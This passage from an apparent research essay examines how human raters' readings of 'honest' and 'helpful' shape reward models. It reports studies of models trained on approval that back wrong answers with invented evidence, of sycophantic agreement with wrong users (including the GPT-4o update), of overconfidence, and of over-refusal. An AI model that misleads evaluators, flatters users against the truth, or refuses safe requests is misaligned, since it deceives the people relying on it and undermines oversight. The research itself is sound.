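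This result can still fit the idea that raters reward a sure tone, because plain statements sound sure too. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States the opening words of an AI system's replies to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time when the reply began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it was a plain statement. When the reply began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

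The datasets lean only slightly against hedged answers, which may have lost because they were worse. As with length, the reward model trained on those datasets had a much stronger preference. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings would mean that raters prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. That figure is weak evidence about real raters, though, because fragments without an answer are strange inputs for a reward model.

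Those datasets and models date from 2023 or earlier, but the penalty for expressing doubt has persisted. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a public ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A good reward model, they argue, should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one. All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias considerably by removing the direction in the models' internal representations that separated hedged from direct answers. They did not study the human choices used to train the models.

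Disliking doubt can be reasonable, because a hedge often signals a mistake. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers placed hedges only where the system was wrong. People's acceptance of those wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. In another version, the researchers placed hedges based on the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, and some landed on correct turns. Acceptance of those turns fell from 87% to 49%, although the differences in this version were not statistically significant overall. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier study in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty earned more trust and satisfaction than either too little or too much confidence. People may well accept doubt when it is informative, but a rater who sees two isolated answers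 can't tell whether it is.

Declining to answer is even less popular. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people evaluate 18 replies each. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with "I'm unable to answer that question", even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. This resembles the election example, except that people did the judging. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that always replied. However, the study measured satisfaction, and someone can find a refusal unsatisfying while recognizing that it is the more honest reply.

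### Evaluators with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the full story. In the other task, they had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved.

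| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story, reward model based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story, reward model based on public chatbot votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Program, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models hardly any more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers more often. The trained models backed wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. One evaluator, given made-up statistics, wrote that they showed the answer was correct. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on the stories, and on the programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

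Researchers dispute how far this reflects ordinary preference training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story text. Training of this kind can teach a model to sound right but not to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with chatbot votes as the reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model showed no sign of gaining reward at the expense of truth. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much of the original result but perhaps not all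 of it.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human evaluations or retrain the models for the other two settings. In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that cutting text is common in practice, and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The finding about the evaluators still stands, since persuasive arguments led them to approve more wrong answers even when they had the story in front of them. But the experiment is poor evidence of how often a normal training run would produce such arguments.

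### Overconfidence without raters

Current models can also become overconfident with no human judgment involved. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary training on right and wrong answers makes calibration worse, because a wild guess is penalized no more than an admission of ignorance. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes on three small models and found that rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence.

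A model's stated confidence may be of little use to a rater. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on one task and found that, for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Some models consistently stated higher confidence than others, so the figure mostly indicated which model had produced it. A rater who rewards a confident answer from such a model is rewarding its habit of stating high confidence. That habit may not have come from raters, so a developer can't infer from a model's overconfidence that its raters misread "honest".

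### Too little checking or a different meaning

For much of this evidence, a simpler explanation than reinterpretation is that raters know what "honest" means but lack the time or knowledge to apply it, or don't make the effort. Opening a link takes a few seconds, so the broken addresses suggest that raters didn't try. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of answers against a list of error types. At the median rate of more than £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes per pair, in which few people could check many facts. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did make an effort, and earned more when they were right, but they were short of time. They were also asked whether the answer was *correct*, which is hard to interpret another way.

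Raters with more knowledge and better access to sources seem to judge citations differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions and could look at the cited sources. Holding length and content constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. In a second, much smaller dataset, raters with doctoral training penalized answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. *SciArena* (2025), which introduced the larger dataset, also found that its raters preferred citations that supported the claims. The public voters in *Search Arena* rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The two groups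 saw different questions and answers, so expertise may not fully explain the contrast, but it is what we would expect if ordinary raters can't tell good citations from bad.

This explanation also fits the preference for plain answers over hedged ones. Someone who can't check a fact may treat doubt as a sign of error even if they want only the truth. Nahar and colleagues' participants are harder to explain this way, since they noticed a difference in accuracy and still preferred false answers to refusals, but they may have been putting usefulness ahead of honesty. No one in these studies asked raters to judge honesty by itself and then say what they had taken it to mean, so it is possible but unproven that some raters equate honesty with a confident tone.

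The two explanations have different remedies. Raters who can't check an answer need time, sources or expertise, and defining "honest" would help them little. Raters who think an honest answer is a firm one could still penalize justified doubt after checking every source.

A developer could separate the two explanations by giving raters the knowledge they lack. In the Vanuatu example, raters would be told that the capital is Port Vila and that the model gets 60% of such questions right. They would then choose the more honest of "It's definitely Port Vila" and "I think it's Port Vila, but I'm not certain". A rater who equates honesty with truth should have no preference, and one who wants the model to be sincere about its uncertainty should pick the second. A rater who regularly picks the first can't be doing so because they lack the facts, so the most likely remaining explanation is how they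 interpret "honest".

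## "Helpful" read as agreeing with the user

A rater who picks the answer that agrees with the user may be choosing well. Suppose two people with colds write to a model. One thinks antibiotics won't help and plans to rest, while the other thinks they will and plans to finish an old packet. Agreeing with the user is good for the first person and bad for the second. A rater who wants accurate answers and a rater who takes "helpful" to mean agreeable will both choose the agreeing answer for the first person, so only their choices in the second case can distinguish them.

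Agreement is also harder to test than length or tone. A developer can lengthen an answer, or remove words like "might" and "probably", without changing its content much, but turning agreement into disagreement changes what the answer claims. Someone therefore has to establish whether the user was right before treating a rater's choice of the agreeing answer as a mistake. This is often impossible because the message concerns taste, faith, or a quarrel that only the user saw.

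Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with or flatters a user when it should offer a correction or qualification. In its 2022 guidance, Anthropic told raters that lying isn't helpful, so a rater who knowingly rewarded a false "You're right" was not using "helpful" as the guidance described it. The guidance is less clear about generous praise for a weak poem.

### The analysis of 15,000 comparisons

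*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the main source of the claim that raters reward sycophancy. The researchers first showed that five AI assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user said they liked it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user asked if they were sure. The developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in human preference comparisons.

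They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight that raters appear to give the feature. The formula adds the weights of the features that A has more of, subtracts the weights of those that B has more of, and converts the total into a probability, as a reward model does with a difference in scores. The Bayesian part is a starting assumption that every weight is close to zero, so a feature gets a large weight only if the data consistently support it.

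The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. A single feature shifted the probability that raters preferred a response by up to about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful answers.

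GPT-4 was asked which answer agreed better with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" that the user had stated or implied. This definition of agreement is broad enough to include answers that aren't sycophantic, such as a meatless recipe for a user who wants a vegetarian dinner.

The weight on agreement also describes pairs that are equal in every other way, including truthfulness. When an answer agrees with the user by saying something false, the weight on agreement raises its chance of winning and the weight on truthfulness lowers it. With weights of 0.20 for agreement and 0.15 for truthfulness, chosen only for illustration, raters would prefer the agreeable falsehood 51% of the time. With the weights swapped, they would prefer it 49% of the time. The regression is good evidence that raters liked agreement, but it doesn't establish that they liked it more than the truth.

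### Raters and other people's misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues also tested agreement directly against truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, from "heat and temperature are the same thing" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space", and ranked them by how likely each was to be true according to the model Claude 2. In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers, one correcting the user and explaining why, and the other supporting the user as convincingly as possible.

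Raters usually preferred the correction to the sycophantic answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Claude 2 behaved similarly, and scored the sycophantic answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time. The sycophantic answers had an advantage, because a reward model had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

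The crowdworkers were not the user who had stated the misconception, and they couldn't look anything up, because the researchers wanted to see how well people can supervise a model on subjects they don't know. A rater who chose the sycophantic answer probably couldn't tell which of two persuasive answers was true. Enjoying being agreed with is a less likely explanation, unless the rater happened to share the mistake. The result resembles the one for evaluators who had three minutes to check an argument about a story, and neither result is strong evidence of what raters take "helpful" to mean.

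### Separating users who were right from users who were wrong

The most thorough reassessment comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort users' claims into seven groups, including valid, invalid, unsupported and contested, and to rate each answer's agreeability from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (an explicit endorsement). Implicit agreement also counts. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the answer calls the scientific picture "complex and still debated". The answer never says that the user is right, but it doesn't challenge the false premise.

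They applied this to 41,783 instances from three datasets: Anthropic's comparisons, votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, the dataset that Meta collected in five countries. Their main measure is

margin = share of pairs where the preferred answer was more agreeable − share where it was less agreeable

| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
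| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the Anthropic data, the margin is large for valid factual claims, where agreeing is usually right, and small for invalid moral ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. The Chatbot Arena data fit this conclusion less well, because their largest margin in the table is for moral claims that the grader judged invalid.

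The researchers also flagged each answer that failed to challenge a claim when it should have. Preferred answers carried this flag more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These differences are small partly because, in at least 80% of pairs, both answers carried the flag or neither did. They are larger when these ties are left out.

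| When the two answers differed, people chose | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more agreeable one | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| The one that wrongly agreed | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| The one that wrongly challenged the user | 41% | 26% | 39% |

Anthropic's raters leaned toward agreement about as much when it was wrong as they did overall. That is less reassuring than a gap of 2.3 points suggests. But these figures compare whole answers, which may also differ in length, fluency or accuracy elsewhere, so some of the 58% may have nothing to do with agreement. The lean in the last row is entirely reasonable, since people disliked answers that corrected a user who had made no mistake. In a dataset where most users are correct, that dislike alone would make them appear to prefer agreement.

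The overall direction is fairly secure, but the figures for particular kinds of claim are less so. In a check on 299 answers, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. When the team regraded the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena pairs with two other models, any two of the three graders agreed only 54–61% of the time on which answer, if either, was more agreeable. All three still found a positive margin in every dataset. A cell such as "invalid moral claims" may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so chance alone could move its margin by about 14 points either way.

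### Playing the user, being the user or giving an opinion

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because their raters had different roles. Anthropic's crowdworkers played the user as a job, picking the more helpful answer in each conversation they held. Chatbot Arena voters are actual users, members of the public who bring their own questions. Community Alignment raters gave personal opinions for a project about how values differ between people, which may have made them think about values more deliberately.

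Users plausibly have more reason than paid raters to prefer agreement. A person who has just described a quarrel with their sister has something to lose if the answer takes the sister's side, unlike a paid rater who made up the quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides direct evidence about users. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic model left participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they trusted and preferred such models.

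The stakes of a mistake also had opposite effects in two of the datasets. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in the Anthropic data. This may be because hired raters grow more careful when an error could do damage, while people with a real problem want more support. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims but seemed open to criticism, they slightly favored the answers that challenged them (a margin of −3.5).

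None of this proves that the role is responsible, because the datasets differ in so many other ways:

- **The claims.** About 92% of the Anthropic conversations contain a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, which has far more claims about the user's own character. Chatbot Arena has the most users who seem closed to disagreement.
- **The answers.** In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had one model write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. One answer might appeal to the user's faith and another might be secular. Both comfort the user, and a set like that will produce many ties in agreeability whatever the rater's role.
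- **The people.** Community Alignment raters come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Among the American raters alone, the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1, although this rests on only 375 pairs, or about 125 choices. For contested claims about the user's own character it was −14.2. The overall figure of +1.5 therefore averages over leans in both directions.

To isolate the effect of the rater's role, a developer would have to show the same pairs of answers to raters randomly assigned to three groups. The first group would judge answers to their own question, the second would imagine having asked it, and the third would judge a stranger's conversation. If the first group accepted more answers that wrongly agreed with the user than the third did, the role would be the likely reason. The experiment is possible but awkward to run because the first group needs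 real questions with known answers.

The criterion also differed. Anthropic asked raters for the more helpful answer, while voters in Chatbot Arena and raters for Community Alignment chose the one they preferred, so they had no criterion to reinterpret. The study's most striking number, +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, therefore shows what some users like and is not evidence that hired raters misread an instruction.

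### Comfort and vagueness in advice

A model can also be sycophantic by sparing the user's feelings. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's *face* to excess. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves that people want to keep up in company. A model can protect it by validating the user's feelings, giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, or accepting the user's framing of the problem without question.

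They compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, and in 10,000 pairs from the Anthropic data. (One of the three advice datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgments by GPT-4 rather than people.)

| Share of answers that | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | Anthropic, preferred | Anthropic, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
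| Avoid clear guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accept the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and vagueness are statistically significant, but those in framing are not. The preference for vague guidance is consistent with the finding that raters lean slightly against expressions of doubt, since someone can be sure of the facts and still avoid telling a friend to leave their husband.

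All of these differences are small. The finished models that Cheng and colleagues tested validated users in 72% of general requests for advice, while people who answered the same requests did so in 22%. That gap is 50 points, compared with 5 points between preferred and rejected answers. Some of the 5-point difference may also reflect good judgment, because it doesn't separate users who needed comfort from users who needed to hear that they were at fault.

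### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a sycophantic model is often cited as proof that human feedback causes sycophancy. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also responded by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company began to withdraw the update three days after the release was completed.

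The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and gave no measurements. It also suspected that the model's memory of earlier conversations had worsened the sycophancy in some cases.

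A thumbs-up is a different kind of evidence from a hired rater's choice between two answers. The user sees one answer, chooses whether to rate it, and gets no criterion for judging it. The conversation is also about the user's own life or work. OpenAI doesn't blame hired raters for the update. The company doesn't say whether their judgments fed into the primary signal, but if they did, the raters had helped keep the problem under control.

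Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were thinking more about tone and style than about sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, the automatic evaluations looked good, and none of the pre-release checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. These testers knew the company's written standards for the model's behavior well, while the users reported only whether they were pleased.

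### How training can turn fair choices into sycophancy

Raters can judge agreement sensibly and still contribute to a sycophantic model. Suppose the user is right in 80% of comparisons, and raters pick the agreeing answer in 60% of those. In the other 20% the user is wrong, and raters pick the agreeing answer only 45% of the time. Overall, they pick it 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57% of the time. A reward model that can detect agreement, but not whether the user is right, will learn to score agreeing answers about 0.28 higher in both cases, even though raters leaned against agreement when the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this risk without a numerical example, and recommend checking and rebalancing the data by kind of claim. They audited only the labels and trained no model on them, so their study doesn't show how much the risk matters in practice.

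The effect of these ratings on sycophancy depends on the model being trained. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize a mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which the direction of change depends on whether the starting model's agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than its other answers. The same raters could thus make one model more sycophantic and another less so. Sharma and colleagues saw something similar with the reward model for Claude 2. Using its scores to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues more generally that most of the evidence is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

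AI judges can introduce the same bias without human raters. Without mentioning sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". In effect, the supportiveness rubric equated being supportive with agreeing, which a developer could have discovered by reading it.

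The researchers then trained a small model against each rubric and another against its opposite. On average, the models wrongly agreed in 39.9% of test cases when trained against the original rubrics and 36.9% when trained against the opposites. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to reward agreement, and 20 values picked at random had no consistent effect. Even without further training, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised wrongful agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

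The strongest case for looking beyond raters for the cause of sycophancy comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. Its three tests checked whether a model gave up correct answers under pressure, whether it sided with the user's stated opinions, and how it handled requests for advice. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. After the preceding stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, each model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it had after preference training. In one model, the largest increase on the opinion test (11.7 points) came after preference training, in a stage that uses rewards a program can verify.

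This is good evidence that the preference stage isn't the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it is weaker evidence about the raters. By a measure based on the models' internal activity, preferred answers were still more sycophantic on average than rejected ones for all three models. Other language models that had already gone through preference training also wrote many of the example answers, so any bias toward sycophancy among raters could have reached the new models through those answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace such an influence, although one dataset of human preferences that they checked scored lower on their measure than the rest of the later training data.

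The evidence suggests that raters in Anthropic's data mildly preferred responses that agreed with the user, even when the user was wrong. A rater might do this because they share the user's mistake, find the correction rude, or believe that helping someone means backing their plans. Only in the last case has the rater reinterpreted "helpful". The raters were not asked about their motives in any of these studies.

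## What a cognitive pretest is and how one would run on this task

A cognitive pretest usually runs in rounds. After each set of interviews, the researchers rewrite whatever people misunderstood and test the new version on other people before paying for the full dataset.

Survey organizations also have an older way to test a questionnaire, the conventional pretest, which dates from about the 1930s. *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* (Presser, Couper and colleagues, 2004) compares it to a dress rehearsal. Each interviewer conducts a few ordinary interviews and then reports what went wrong. This reveals awkward wording and missing answer options, because people hesitate or object. It is poor at revealing misunderstood words, because people can misunderstand a question and still answer it without any sign of trouble. A pilot batch of preference comparisons has the same weakness,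 since a rater who takes "helpful" to mean thorough will choose a response as readily as anyone else.

In the mid-1960s, William Belson tested survey questions by asking people how they had understood them. Interviewers with two weeks' training held 265 interviews in London, each on the day after an ordinary survey interview. They reminded people of a question and their answer, asked what they had thought the question meant, and had them work out the answer again aloud. Then they asked prepared follow-up questions, each testing a suspicion about that question. Presser and colleagues suggest that the method had little influence because it took so much work. Cognitive interviews became routine only after 1985, when the US National Center for Health Statistics opened a laboratory for them. Interviewers now ask the question and the follow-ups in one sitting, since people can't reliably reconstruct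 what they were thinking the day before.

### What each technique exposes

When raters *think aloud*, they say whatever passes through their minds as they choose between responses. This shows what they notice before anyone has suggested what to look for. A rater may say "this one's longer" or "I'll skip the link". But a rater who misunderstands a word without hesitating over it has little reason to mention it.

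*Verbal probes* are the interviewer's follow-up questions. They can be general ("What were you thinking?") or about one term. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, suggest that probes about a specific question may be better than thinking aloud at finding words that people understand differently than the researcher does.

In *paraphrasing*, the rater restates the question from memory. This exposes words that the rater has dropped or replaced. Anthropic asked its raters for the "more helpful and honest" answer, and a rater who restates this as "the more informative one" has dropped the word "honest".

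*Vignettes* are short invented cases that test where a word stops applying. The interviewer changes one detail at a time and asks whether the word still fits. People often find judging cases easier than giving a definition, and two raters who define "harmful" identically may still apply it to different cases.

Probes can also create the problem they are meant to find. Conrad and Blair (2003) quote two real exchanges in *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*. In one, a respondent pauses over a question about the cost of transporting radioactive waste. The interviewer asks whether something was unclear, and the respondent says they weren't sure who was producing the waste. In the other, a respondent shows no trouble with a question about how the police treat domestic violence, but the interviewer asks what "just a family matter" means. If the reply to such a probe is confused, a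 listener can't tell whether the respondent was confused before it, because people can understand a phrase well enough to answer a question and still be unable to define it.

"Helpful" is a word of this kind, so an interviewer should start by asking about a choice the rater has just made ("What made this one more helpful?") and ask for definitions at the end.

### A protocol for the 2022 comparisons

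Anthropic could have pretested its 2022 task on ten US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it found most of its raters. The researchers would first make the choices themselves and write down their reasons, so that they had an intended meaning to compare with the raters' interpretations. If the researchers disagreed with one another, the wording would not be ready for raters.

Each interview would last about an hour, with the rater's screen shared and recorded. The rater reads the real instructions, practices thinking aloud on something unrelated, and then talks to the model for a few turns, because Anthropic's raters judged answers to their own messages. The rater then chooses between answers in six prepared pairs, with the order reversed for half of the raters. The interviewer says nothing until the rater has clicked, then always asks an open question about what decided the choice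 before using the more specific probes in the table. The interviewer must save probes about length or feelings until the rater has made all six choices, since they would show the rater what the interviewer is looking for.

| Request | Answers | Rater picks the | Specific probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 350°F in Celsius? | "About 177°C", or the same figure within three paragraphs on the history of the two scales | More helpful and honest | What could the user do with this answer that they couldn't do with the other? |
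| Which is Africa's deepest lake? | "Lake Victoria, without a doubt", or "I don't know, but an atlas would tell you" | More helpful and honest | How did honesty come into it? |
| My sourdough starter smells of alcohol, so I'm throwing it out. | "Good idea, better safe than sorry", or "That usually means it needs feeding" | More helpful and honest | How would the user feel about each answer, and did that matter to you? |
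| How do I get back at my neighbor? | Advice to poison the neighbor's dog, or advice to slash the neighbor's tires | More harmful | Would you be happy for someone to receive the other answer? |
| Tell me a joke about accountants. | A row of question marks, or a joke that calls accountants dull | More harmful | What would a good answer have looked like? |
| Which cleaning products should I never mix? | A warning that bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas, or "I can't help with that" | More harmful | Who could come to harm, and how? |

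The lake question needs the same extra step as the Vanuatu example. After the rater's first choice, the interviewer reveals that the correct answer is Lake Tanganyika and asks whether the rater would still choose the same way. A rater who still prefers the answer "Lake Victoria" because "at least it tried" may be putting helpfulness above honesty, which the instruction allows. Survey researchers call a question that asks about two things at once *double-barreled*. If several raters resolved this conflict differently, the fix would be to split the question or rank the qualities.

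The neighbor and accountant pairs test the comparison task more than raters' understanding of the word "harmful", since they recreate two kinds of choice that caused problems in Anthropic's harmlessness data. If raters pick the accountant joke as more harmful but say a good answer would be a funny, harmless joke, the developer learns before collecting any preference data that the comparison will reward nonsense. In the cleaning pair, a rater who picks the warning as more harmful may be taking "harmful" to mean "about a dangerous subject", which could teach a model to over-refuse.

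Vignettes would fill the last part of the hour. For "harmful", one series might consist of answers that give the wrong release year for a film, the wrong time for the last bus, and the wrong dose of a children's medicine. The rater would say which answers count as harmful for this task. Partway through its project, Anthropic suggested to its regular raters that they count inaccuracy as harm. A series like this would have shown in advance which raters already did.

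In an invented exchange about the oven temperature, the rater picks the three-paragraph answer, saying it "really goes into it". The interviewer asks what made it more helpful, and the rater says that it took the question seriously, while the other one felt lazy. After the remaining pairs, the interviewer returns to this one and asks what the user could do with the long answer that they couldn't do with the short one. "Nothing, really," says the rater. "They both say 177. But I'd feel that somebody had made an effort for me." Asked to choose again, the rater keeps the long answer.

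This rater takes "helpful" to mean "showing effort". A rater who was only using length as a shortcut would probably have switched to the short answer at this point.

### Coding the interviews and changing the wording

After each round, two people separately code the problems they find in the recordings. Blair and Conrad used a scheme with two categories, which would also suit this task. A *semantic* problem occurs when the person understands the question differently from how it was meant, and only this kind calls for a new definition. A *task* problem is anything else likely to cause a wrong answer, such as missing facts or a pair with no acceptable option.

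Blair and Conrad also distinguish a problem's prevalence (how often it occurs) from its severity (how much it distorts the answer when it does). As with the survey question about smoking 100 cigarettes, an unintended reading of "helpful" affects the data only where it leads to a different answer. If 20% of raters reward effort, and doing so reverses their choice in 10% of pairs, 2% of the labels change. Because these changes all favor the same kind of answer, they can do more damage than the same number of random errors.

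A workable rule would be to change the wording when two raters show the same unintended reading, that reading determined at least one choice by each of them, and both coders identify it in the recordings. One rater is enough if the reading could cause serious harm, as when someone marks a correct safety warning as the harmful answer. Gordon Willis, whose 2005 book is a standard guide to the method, also holds that one interview can be enough to support a finding.

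Waiting for a second rater to show the same problem reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. The developer should therefore carry single cases into the next round and add a pair or a probe aimed at the suspected reading. That ought to make the reading easier to find, although the interviewers in Blair and Conrad's study rewrote their probes after five interviews and did not find significantly more problems in the next four. New raters have to test any changed wording, because a revised instruction can be misread too.

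### How many interviews it takes

Suppose that a share p of raters hold some reading, and that an interview with one of them exposes it with probability s. A single interview then finds the reading with probability ps and misses it with probability 1 − ps. If the interviews are independent, the probability that n of them find it at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

This is the formula that Blair and Conrad use for problems in survey questions. The table applies it to readings of different prevalence.

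| Share of raters with the reading | 10 interviews, s = 1 | 10 interviews, s = 0.5 | 20 interviews, s = 1 | 20 interviews, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 22% | 64% | 40% |
| 20% | 89% | 65% | 99% | 88% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 94% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Ten interviews will very probably find a reading that half of all raters share, but will more often than not miss one that only a twentieth share. Solving for n gives the number of interviews needed for a chosen probability:

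n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − ps)

A developer needs 22 interviews for a 90% chance of finding a reading that a fifth of raters hold, if s, the chance that an interview with one of those raters reveals it, is 0.5. For a problem that affects 5% of people, Blair and Conrad calculate that a 95% chance of finding it takes 65 interviews if s is 0.9 and 148 if s is 0.4.

More interviews are needed if the wording is changed only after at least two raters show the reading. With p at 0.2 and s at 0.5, ten interviews have a 26% chance of exposing the reading in at least two raters. Three rounds of ten have an 82% chance, provided the relevant wording stays the same throughout.

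Nobody can measure p and s separately, but there is reason to expect s to be low for reinterpretations. Blair and Conrad point out that people who don't understand a question get stuck, which produces evidence, while people who misunderstand it simply answer. The prepared pairs are meant to compensate for this by making different readings lead to different choices. The formula also assumes that the raters are a random sample and that the interviews are independent. The interviews may not be independent if the interviewer is sure that everyone knows what "helpful" means, because that interviewer may overlook the same misreading ten times in a row.

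Survey researchers usually hold few interviews, commonly 5 to 15 per round according to Willis, as cited in *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (Blair, Conrad and colleagues, 2006). To see what so few interviews miss, Blair and Conrad took 60 questions from established surveys, deliberately worsened the wording of each, and had ten interviewers test them on 90 people. Coders found 210 different problems in the recordings. The researchers then drew random samples of various sizes from the 90 interviews and counted how many of the 210 problems each sample contained.

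| Interviews in the sample | Share of the 210 problems found, on average |
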